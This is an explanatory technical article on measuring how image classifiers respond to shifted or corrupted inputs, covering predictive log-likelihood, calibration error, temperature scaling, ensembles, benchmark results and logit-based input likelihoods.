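# Likelihoods and information criteria as measures of how classifiers respond to shifted or augmented inputs

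## Classifiers trained on clean data and tested on transformed inputs

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Engineers fit it to labelled examples, and it usually does well on new pictures from the same source. In use, pictures often differ from those examples because of camera shake, fog or a page scanned at an angle. Researchers therefore measure how a classifier's output changes after a rotation, a blur or added noise. Accuracy is the usual measure. Other scores are based on likelihoods, the probabilities or densities that a model assigns to data, and on information criteria, statistical formulas that estimate how well a fitted model will do on new data. These scores use different information, and they can disagree about the same model and the same pictures.

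### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts from a tiny problem: a grey picture of two by two pixels that shows a cat, a chicken or a dog. From the four pixel values the classifier computes one real number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. Say that for one picture of a cat they come out at 3, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

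$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for chicken and 0.042 for dog. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities untouched. The softmax throws away the overall level of the logits, and the log-sum-exp score, an attempt to read a likelihood of the picture itself out of a classifier, depends on that level.

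Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the cross-entropy. For one example, this is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class, so for the cat above it is $-\log 0.844 = 0.17$, with natural logarithms. Minimising its average over the training set is the same as maximising the likelihood of the training labels. Squared error can give the same loss to a right and a wrong prediction. Fleuret's lecture slides *Cross-entropy loss* give a three-class example where the target is (1, 0, 0) and two models output (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, 1). The first output scores the correct class well above the others and the second scores it below both, but each has a mean squared error of 1. With the outputs as logits, cross-entropy is 0.09 for the first and 1.86 for the second.

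Now suppose somebody blurs the cat picture, or turns it on its side, and runs the same classifier again. With invented but plausible logits:

| Picture | Logits (cat, chicken, dog) | Probability of cat | Decision | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.84 | cat | 0.17 |
| Blurred | 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.47 | cat | 0.76 |
| Rotated | 0.5, 1.5, 0.2 | 0.22 | chicken | 1.49 |

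The blur does not change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same, while the loss more than quadruples. Published results also show this kind of disagreement between scores. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) reports four scores on corrupted images. Compared with one baseline, the proposed model has better accuracy and a better Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities), but about the same cross-entropy and calibration error (the mismatch between predicted confidence and actual accuracy).

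### One frozen model, two test sets

The basic measurement is short. Train a model on clean data. Take a validation set, meaning labelled examples held out of training, and apply the transformation once to every input in it. Keep the labels, then score the same frozen model on both versions. Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, write the transformed set as

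$$D'_{\text{val}} = \{(a(x), y) : (x, y) \in D_{\text{val}}\}$$

where $a$ is the transformation, possibly a random one. "Once" matters for random transformations: each picture gets one draw of the rotation angle or the noise, and the result is a fixed test set. "Clean" is a relative word here. In their ImageNet experiments (ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) the clean data had already gone through pixel normalisation and random cropping. Clean data lack the transformation under study, and that is all the word promises.

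How to report the difference is less obvious than it looks. One can subtract the two accuracies or divide them; the ratio is what Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call Affinity. Both choices bring the clean score into the result, and this can reverse a ranking. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still the more accurate on shifted data, although it lost 14 points and the first only 5. Their remedy is to fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy across ordinary models, and then to credit a model $f$ only with what lies above the curve:

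$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

They call $\rho$ effective robustness. It needs a whole population of models before it can say anything about one.

The same ambiguity runs through ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted pictures, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying 15 corruptions at 5 severities to the ImageNet validation images. The protocol takes the clean error rate first and then the error $E_{s,c}$ at each severity $s$ of each corruption $c$. Since fog is harder than a change of brightness, they divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network:

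$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A relative version first subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted errors. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network than AlexNet, averages 76.7% on the first measure and 105.0% on the relative one. It therefore makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more when images are corrupted, so a paper that reports only one of these measures can mislead readers.

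### Why the model stays frozen

The score measures how an existing model responds to transformed pictures. Training on those pictures would change the model, and the score would then mix the effects of the transformation and the new training. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues give this as a reason for applying the augmentation only to validation data.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show the size of the problem in *LAION-C*. They designed six artificial distortions, such as pasting stray image patches over the object or rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and fine-tuned a large vision model on more than 336,000 training images that carried them. Accuracy over 16 broad classes rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the pasted patches, from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures cut into bent vertical lines. On undistorted images it fell only slightly, from 99.8%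 to 99.2%. The fine-tuned figures show how much usable signal remains in the distorted images. They are a poor guide to how the model would perform on a distortion it had not trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions. Earlier work they cite found that fine-tuning on one type of blur did not improve performance on other blurs.

Even with a frozen model, a transformed input is not shifted if the model's training data already contained the transformation. Photographs scraped from the web include plenty of blur and JPEG damage, and Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer presents anything new to models trained on them. They support this with a distance between the feature statistics of two image collections, which is about 40 between ImageNet-C and the web collection LAION and about 70 between their own distorted set and LAION. The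 distance is a rough measure, but the argument does not depend heavily on it, since a search of LAION easily turns up corrupted-looking pictures. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still uses the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as its clean reference and ImageNet-C as one of its shifted sets.

### Augmentations, corruptions and natural shifts

An augmentation is a transformation applied to training examples in the hope that a model trained on the varied copies will do better on ordinary test data. Flips, crops and small rotations are typical, but an augmentation need not look realistic. Cutout blanks a square of the image, and mixup blends two images. A corruption is a transformation applied to test inputs, usually to imitate damage such as sensor noise or frost on a lens. The two differ only in how they are used, and they can overlap. Gaussian noise is used as both, and the ImageNet-C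 rules allow cropping in training even though it resembles the translations in a companion test set.

Taori and colleagues use the term "natural shifts" only for test sets of unmodified images. Examples include ImageNetV2, a new collection made by imitating ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses both, along with a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions. Such test sets are closer to what a deployed model encounters, but most have no clean original for each shifted picture, so they can't be used for scores that compare a picture with its own transformed copy. In a 2020 study of 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones.

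### What the shift changes, and the rotated 6

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, $p(x, y)$, factors as either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector that is trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease and then used during a January outbreak. If the true rate rises to 5%, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is 20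 times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, then by Bayes' rule the probability of pneumonia given the shadow rises from 2% to 51%, even though the X-rays of sick patients look the same as before.

In the remaining case, often called concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while the inputs stay the same. The textbook's example is the word for a soft drink, which varies across the United States.

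Researchers define these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one in which $p(y \mid x)$ changes, the opposite of the usual meaning. Their own definition restricts covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label. In object recognition, the object arguably causes the image, so their scheme, read strictly, would class a blurred test set as concept shift, because blur changes $p(x \mid y)$ but not $p(y)$. Robustness researchers mostly ignore this causal condition. Li and colleagues, for instance, describe their distortions as covariate shift solely because $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same.

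The assumption that a transformation preserves the label can fail. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If the test set keeps the label 6, a classifier that predicts 9 has read the picture correctly but is scored as wrong. If every picture in a balanced set of the ten digits were rotated this way, a classifier that read every digit correctly would be marked wrong on the 6s and 9s, a fifth of the total. The effect on the likelihood is larger. A model that gives the kept label a probability of 0.001 has a cross-entropy of 6.9 on that one picture, forty times its loss on the clean cat. If each picture is rotated with probability one half, a 6-shaped picture has the label 6 about half the time and 9 otherwise, so no classifier can average a loss below $\log 2 = 0.69$ on those shapes.

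Transforming an input can make its original label wrong. For photographs of house numbers, the training recipe in *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) omits rotation. It also omits sideways shifts, since an 8 pushed half out of the frame can pass for a 3. In an experiment with upside-down digits, *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports particular trouble with 6 and 9, whereas ordinary training still got 86% of the nearly symmetrical zeros right. Smaller rotations are safer, and *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) puts the helpful range for most image tasks at 1 to 30 degrees. Severity also matters for blur and noise, because a picture of a cat blurred to plain grey no longer shows a cat. A drop in any score that uses the original labels may therefore come from the model, the labels, or both.

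### Ensembles, posteriors and AUROC

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, typically on the same data from different random starting points. Averaging their probabilities often gives a better prediction than a single model does. The spread among their probabilities is also informative. For example, five models may all assign "cat" a probability near 0.84 for a clean picture of a cat, but assign it probabilities ranging from 0.2 to 0.9 once the picture is blurred.

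A posterior over parameters expresses a similar idea in the language of Bayesian statistics. Rather than settle on one setting $w$ of the parameters, it gives every setting a probability in the light of the training data $D$. For a classifier, Bayes' rule says

$$\log p(w \mid D) = \sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \log p(w) - \log Z$$

where $p(w)$ is the prior, the weight a setting had before any data came in, and $Z$ does not depend on $w$. The sum is minus the total cross-entropy on the training set, so settings that fit the labels well get more weight. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network. Researchers draw approximate samples from it, or use an ensemble as a rough substitute.

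AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. If three clean pictures score 5, 4 and 2 and two blurred ones score 3 and 1, the clean picture scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83 on a scale of 100. Chance is 50, and a figure well below 50 means that the score ranks the groups backwards. The groups may be clean and transformed inputs, or they may be a model's correct answers and its mistakes, which *A Canary in the Neural Mine* aims to tell apart. These are different tasks because a classifier can be right about many blurred pictures.

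### The scores and what they require

"Log-likelihood" may mean $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log of the probability a classifier gives to the correct label, or $\log p(x)$, the log of the density a model assigns to the input. "WAIC" may mean Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, which uses a model's training data to estimate its loss on new data, or a score for a single new input, the mean of $\log p(x)$ over an ensemble minus its variance over the ensemble.

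The last column of the table concerns the moment of scoring, after training is over.

| Score | Labels? | Several models? | Training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, and Affinity | Yes | No | No |
| Predictive log-likelihood (of the correct label) | Yes | No | No |
| Log-sum-exp score | No | No | No |
| Input log-likelihood from a generative model | No | No, but it needs that separate model | No |
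| Ensemble WAIC score | No | Yes | No |
| Watanabe's WAIC | Yes, for the training data | Yes, posterior samples | Yes |
| Information criteria corrected for covariate shift | Yes, for the training data | Depends on the criterion | Yes, and the ratio of test to training density |
| Agreement between outputs on an input and its transformed copy | No | No | No |
| Estimates of accuracy on unlabelled shifted data | Usually for clean data only | Some methods | Some methods |

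## The log-likelihood of the correct label

The predictive log-likelihood registers changes that accuracy misses, such as the lower probability of "cat" for the blurred picture. For $n$ labelled test inputs it is

$$\text{LL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct label is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed on data the model did not train on. An average NLL of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of the correct labels' probabilities is one half. For each example, the log-likelihood is the logit of the correct class minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits.

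### Why the true probabilities score best

If pictures of a certain kind show a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 on them. The expected loss is 0.765 at 0.9 and 0.693 at 0.5, and it is lowest at 0.7. Accuracy is the same at 0.7 and 0.9 because the classifier answers "cat" in both cases.

The general argument is short. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the label for some input and $p$ the classifier's distribution. The expected loss of $p$, minus the expected loss of $q$ itself, is

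$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k + \sum_k q_k \log q_k = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative (because $\log t \le t - 1$) and is zero only when $p = q$. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, call a loss proper if predicting the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

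Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the label that occurred. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, describe it as essentially the only strictly proper score with this property. A known drawback, described by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, is that it over-emphasizes tail probabilities. Suppose 99 pictures each have a loss of 0.1, and the classifier gives the correct label of one more picture a probability of one in a million. That picture has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average over the hundred from 0.10 to 0.24. A few mislabelled pictures in a transformed test set can therefore change the NLL substantially. Under the Brier score, summed over classes, no single picture can score more than 2.

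### Label ambiguity and model error

Let $q(x, y)$ now be the joint distribution of the transformed inputs and their original labels. Multiplying and dividing by $q(y \mid x)$ inside the logarithm splits the expected NLL in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q(x)}\big[H(q(\cdot \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q(x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the input determines the label. Its average over inputs is the loss that a perfect classifier would still have. A transformation can create this loss. For example, blurring images from ten equally common classes to plain grey raises it to $\log 10 = 2.30$. The divergence term is the model's own error.

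The NLL alone can't separate label ambiguity from model error. A classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half on every image in a two-class test set has an NLL of 0.69. If blur has erased every difference between the classes, one half is the right answer and the whole NLL is due to label ambiguity. If a person could still label every image correctly, it is entirely due to model error.

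Separating the two terms requires outside information. Several human labels per transformed picture would give an estimate of $q(y \mid x)$. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, train text classifiers on such distributions of crowd labels, because a single label per example loses information about ambiguous cases. However, their test data have only single labels, so the test scores still mix the two terms. Training a better model on the transformed inputs can also help, because any model's expected NLL is an upper bound on the entropy term, and a better model tightens that bound. The fine-tuning experiment in *LAION-C* gives similar evidence using accuracy. Fine-tuning removed most of the mistakes on pictures cut into bent lines, so those mistakes came from the model.

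Ambiguity matters less when two models are tested on the same transformed test set, because the entropy term is identical for both and the difference in expected NLL equals the difference in divergence. It matters a great deal when one model is tested on two transformations, such as a rotation and a heavy blur, because the entropy can differ between them. Ranking transformations by NLL therefore gives weaker evidence about the model than ranking models on one transformation.

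### Calibration and refinement

A different split starts from the classifier's outputs. Write $f(x)$ for the vector of probabilities and $C$ for the actual class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same vector. Then, as Berta and colleagues set out,

$$\text{expected NLL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]$$

The first term, the calibration error, is zero if every probability the classifier outputs matches the actual frequency of the class. For example, cats must make up 80% of the pictures to which it gives "cat" a probability of 0.8. The second term, the refinement error, measures how uncertain the label remains once the output is known. A classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every picture is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell pictures apart, so its whole loss is refinement error.

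Berta and colleagues also show that the refinement error equals the lowest loss that any reprocessing of the outputs could reach, $\min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)$. Both terms can therefore be estimated by fitting a correction to the outputs on labelled data and measuring the loss again. The remaining loss estimates the refinement error, and the reduction estimates the calibration error. Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling as the correction, which has only one adjustable parameter and so may miss part of the calibration error. The missed part is then counted as refinement error.

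Refinement error is the label ambiguity from the previous split plus a grouping loss, which occurs when a classifier gives the same output to inputs with different label probabilities. Model error is the calibration error plus this grouping loss. Blurring can raise label ambiguity, grouping loss and calibration error at once.

Most papers measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy over the bins:

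$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

ECE is easy to read, but its value depends on the choice of bins, and it is neither a proper scoring rule nor the calibration term of the NLL. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model can minimise ECE by returning the same uniform probabilities for every input.

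### One model at several temperatures

Consider a two-class model whose preferred class always leads the other by the same logit gap $g$. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$ on a correct prediction and $g$ more than that on a wrong one. With accuracy $a$, the NLL is

$$\text{NLL} = \log(1 + e^{-g}) + (1 - a)\,g$$

If a transformation lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%, the NLL rises by $0.15g$. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 halves $g$, and therefore halves the rise, without changing any predicted label.

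| Logit gap | Confidence | NLL at 95% accuracy | NLL at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.218 | 0.818 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.640 |
| 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.227 | 0.527 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.292 | 0.500 |

The model scores slightly better on clean data with a gap of 4 than with a gap of 2, but much worse on transformed data. The two networks make the same mistakes on the same pictures, but the drop is 0.600 with a gap of 4 and 0.300 with a gap of 2, so a reader who compared the drops might conclude that one network is twice as fragile as the other.

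At each accuracy, NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. This minimum is 0.199 on clean data and 0.500 on transformed data. If the model is equally accurate for both of its answers, these minima are the refinement errors. In that case, at a gap of 4, the NLL on transformed data is 0.818, of which 0.318 is calibration error that a different temperature would remove.

### The calibrated log-likelihood

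Ashukha and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's optimal temperature. In one example, they tested ensembles of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Averaging the predictions over several augmented copies of each test image lowered the ensembles' log-likelihood at the default temperature of 1 but raised it after temperature scaling.

Their remedy, the calibrated log-likelihood, works as follows:

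1. Divide the test set at random into two equal halves.
2. On one half, find the temperature $T$ that maximises the mean of $\log \text{softmax}(f(x)/T)_y$.
3. Compute the log-likelihood of the other half at that temperature.
4. Swap the halves and do the same again.
5. Repeat with five random divisions and average the results.

No picture helps to choose the temperature at which it is itself scored. The repetition reduces the noise that comes from any one division.

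Across the models in the study, the correlation with accuracy was above 0.86 for the raw log-likelihood and above 0.95 for the calibrated version. This is partly expected, because in the two-class example the NLL at the best temperature depends only on accuracy. Real classifiers vary in confidence from picture to picture, so the calibrated log-likelihood still carries some information beyond accuracy, but calibration removes much of the difference between the two. Ashukha and colleagues measured these correlations only on clean data, so the two scores may not agree as closely over a set of corruptions.

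### Fitting the temperature on clean or shifted data

The choice of data for fitting the temperature hardly matters when the test data is clean, because both halves come from the training distribution, but it does matter for transformed inputs. Fitting on labelled transformed pictures removes most of the calibration error, and the remaining loss shows how much information about the label the logits still contain. Fitting only on clean pictures shows the quality of the probabilities for a user who has no labels from the new conditions. In the two-class example, these choices give losses of 0.500 and 0.640, respectively. It is best to report both, since the difference is the part of the loss that refitting the temperature could remove. Wright and Augenstein use the calibrated log-likelihood alongside the F1 score on shifted text data, for example when they train a model on one textual-entailment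 dataset and test it on another.

Using a temperature fitted on clean data assumes that probabilities calibrated for the clean distribution also work on the shifted one, as Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*. They instead corrupt the labelled calibration pictures at several intensities and fit one temperature to each version. For an unlabelled test set, they use the temperature from the version whose average confidence is closest to that of the test pictures. In their example, the test pictures have an elastic distortion and the calibration pictures are pixelated, and the version with the closest average confidence also gives the lowest calibration error. A simpler variant fits one temperature to all the corrupted versions together and does about as well.

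*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) likewise reports that a temperature tuned on labelled source data often fails to transfer. It proposes choosing a foundation model's temperature without labels, so that the model's predictions on the test set are close to those of a task-specific base model. The chosen temperature is only as reliable as the base model's confidence, which usually becomes somewhat too high under shift.

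A single temperature also typically lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike, because the fitted value is usually above 1. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) makes this observation and trains a small network to predict a separate temperature for each input. Inputs that look unusual for their class can then lose confidence while typical ones gain it.

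None of these methods can work in every case. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that without assumptions about how labels depend on inputs in the new domain, no procedure that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration. For some pair of target domains that look identical without labels, every procedure has a calibration error of at least 1/4 on one of them. Calibrating on corrupted pictures relies on the new shift resembling the artificial one, which is often a reasonable assumption for blur and noise.

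### The 2019 benchmark

Later work on this subject usually starts from a study by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained classifiers on clean data and scored them on increasingly shifted versions of it. They rotated and translated handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet, they applied 16 types of distortion at 5 intensities each. They also tested classifiers on newsgroup posts from unfamiliar topics and on Criteo, a set of 37 million advertising records, with some entries replaced by random tokens.

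They compared an unadjusted network with temperature scaling fitted on clean validation data, an ensemble of ten networks, dropout (which averages predictions made with random units switched off), and several approximate Bayesian methods. The table gives the median over all shifted versions of each dataset. Lower values are better.

| Dataset and score | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Dropout |
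|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 1.120 | 0.871 | 0.653 | 0.771 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| ImageNet, NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 2.446 | 3.046 |
| ImageNet, ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Criteo, NLL | 0.788 | 0.829 | 0.552 | 0.577 |
| Criteo, ECE | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.085 |

Temperature scaling doesn't change refinement, so it affects only calibration. It helped considerably on CIFAR-10 and slightly on ImageNet, but did harm on Criteo. Ensembles had the lowest median NLL on all three datasets, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the ensembles' advantage, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or strong shifts.

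ECE and NLL sometimes rank methods differently in these results. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the ECE of the unadjusted network but a worse NLL. On Criteo, the ensemble cut the NLL by 30% but slightly raised the ECE. On the rotated digits, the methods differed little in accuracy but more in Brier score. Variational inference, which learns a distribution over each weight, had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shifts.

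Ovadia and colleagues concluded that calibration worsens as shift increases, whatever the method, and that good calibration on clean data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Their image networks were ResNets with 20 and 50 layers.

### Newer vision and language models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared ResNet, ViT and Swin networks with the newer ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on clean ImageNet and 95 corrupted versions of it. The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. As the corruptions grew stronger, the newer networks became less accurate but their ECE fell, because shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy and this offset part of their initial underconfidence.

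The two-class model behaves the same way. At a gap of 1.39, it is underconfident on clean data, where its confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 95%. When accuracy falls to 80%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its NLL rises from 0.292 to 0.500 because refinement worsens by more than calibration improves. A falling ECE on corrupted images therefore does not mean that the predictions are better.

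It also shows how recalibration can make predictions worse under shift. Fitting the temperature on clean data moves the gap to 2.94, which improves the clean NLL from 0.292 to 0.199 but worsens the shifted NLL from 0.500 to 0.640. Hekler and colleagues observed a similar effect in EVA, where temperature scaling on clean data raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. On clean data, the same technique lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. After fine-tuning on pictures of skin lesions, however, ConvNeXt and BEiT showed the older pattern, in which calibration error and classification error rise together. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the behaviour on ImageNet comes from pretraining on huge amounts of similar data.

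*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks under realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or a different staining protocol. For single models, the most reliable way to improve calibration under shift was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the clean calibration set. The number added was about a tenth of the set's size. Temperature scaling with these photographs worked at least as well as a method designed for shifts, though calibration on clean data often got worse. For ensembles, adding the photographs often did harm, and the best results under shift came from calibrating each member on clean data alone before averaging. Models fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, with or without a shift.

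However, large-scale pretraining does not always keep classifiers calibrated on shifted inputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted simple classifiers on top of 16 frozen image encoders and tested them on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other damage. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, the ECE on clean pictures was 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery and 0.024 for general-purpose encoders. Under cloud of severity 3, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the decline in calibration. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. At the highest cloud severity, mean accuracy was 0.15, but a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would still have accepted nearly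 all predictions, so any estimate of accuracy from average confidence would fail badly.

Afrin and Shihab studied language models used as judges, which read another model's answer and estimate the probability that it is correct. They tested 13 judges in eight domains, including arithmetic, code and summaries, and examined 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. In the main set of 448 transfers, the mean Brier score in the new domain was 0.414 before any recalibration, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always giving a probability of one half. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new domain had a harm rate of 0.09, against 0.34 for Platt scaling (a temperature plus an offset) fitted on the old domain. Individual results are noisy because each test set held only 24 items, but the advantage of having a few labels from the new domain is large.

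The same paper shows why a drop in accuracy is a poor guide to a drop in calibration. Suppose a judge assigns half the answers a 1/4 probability of being correct and the rest a 3/4 probability. In one domain, those probabilities match the share of correct answers. In another, three quarters of the answers given the lower probability are correct, and a quarter of those given the higher one. Accuracy is 1/2 in both domains and the assigned probabilities have the same distribution, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 1/2 in the second.

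Training methods can improve calibration on shifted inputs. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that language models trained to state their confidence on mathematics problems are better calibrated on science and trivia questions, although clear deviations from perfect calibration remain. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most rival methods at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ECE doesn't measure refinement, so this result doesn't establish a better log-likelihood.

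### When a higher log-likelihood goes with a worse answer

Researchers often use a good log-likelihood as a stand-in for something else they want to know. Deshpande and colleagues constructed cases where this substitution fails, all of them regression problems, in which the model predicts a number.

In one case they drew 100 points from a line with noise that grows along it, then fitted a model that assumes constant noise to test whether the slope differs from zero. The exact posterior puts the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability, so it does. They then widened an approximate posterior step by step, and the test log-likelihood rose because the wider predictions covered more of the scattered points. The version with the highest score put the slope between −0.29 and 1.99, which leaves open whether it differs from zero. The same problem arose without deliberate widening when they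 used test log-likelihood to choose the learning rate for SWAG, a standard approximation method. Its interval grew from [−1.96, −1.79] to [−4.46, 0.74].

Even with a correct model, some approximate posteriors had a higher test log-likelihood than the exact one when there were only ten training points. Test log-likelihood measures how close the predictions come to the process that generated the data. With so few points, the exact posterior's predictions can be some way from that process, and those of a less faithful approximation can be closer. This matters whenever researchers use log-likelihood to judge how well an ensemble or a sampling method approximates a neural network's posterior.

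A model with a better log-likelihood can also make worse point predictions. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 training points around a straight line, with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. One model had the correct line but assumed normal noise, while the other had the correct noise distribution but a fixed error of 0.45 in its intercept. On 395,000 test points, the model with the wrong line had the better log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) but the larger root mean square error (1.025 against 1.000), and more data would not change this result.

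NLL and accuracy can also rank classifiers differently. On transformed pictures, the two-class model with a logit gap of 4 has an accuracy of 80% and an NLL of 0.818, while a second model with a gap of 1.1 has an accuracy of 75% and an NLL of 0.562. By NLL, the second model is the better choice for a system that acts on the probabilities without adjusting them, but it makes a quarter more mistakes, so it is worse for a system that only needs the class.

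## The input log-likelihood read from a classifier's logits

The predictive log-likelihood needs labels, and the pictures a classifier receives in use rarely have them. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) proposed that the logits of any classifier also define a log-likelihood of the picture itself, $\log p(x)$, which needs no label. For ordinary classifiers, however, this number usually has little to do with how common such pictures were in the training data.

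### From logits to an unnormalised density

Treat the exponential of each logit as a weight for the picture and the class together:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the total of these weights over all classes and all possible pictures, so that the probabilities add up to one. Summing over the classes removes the label:

$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)} - \log Z$$

The first term on the right is the log-sum-exp score, $S(x)$. Its negative is called the energy, a term from physics, where low-energy states are more probable. Dividing $p(x, y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the ordinary softmax, so this interpretation doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

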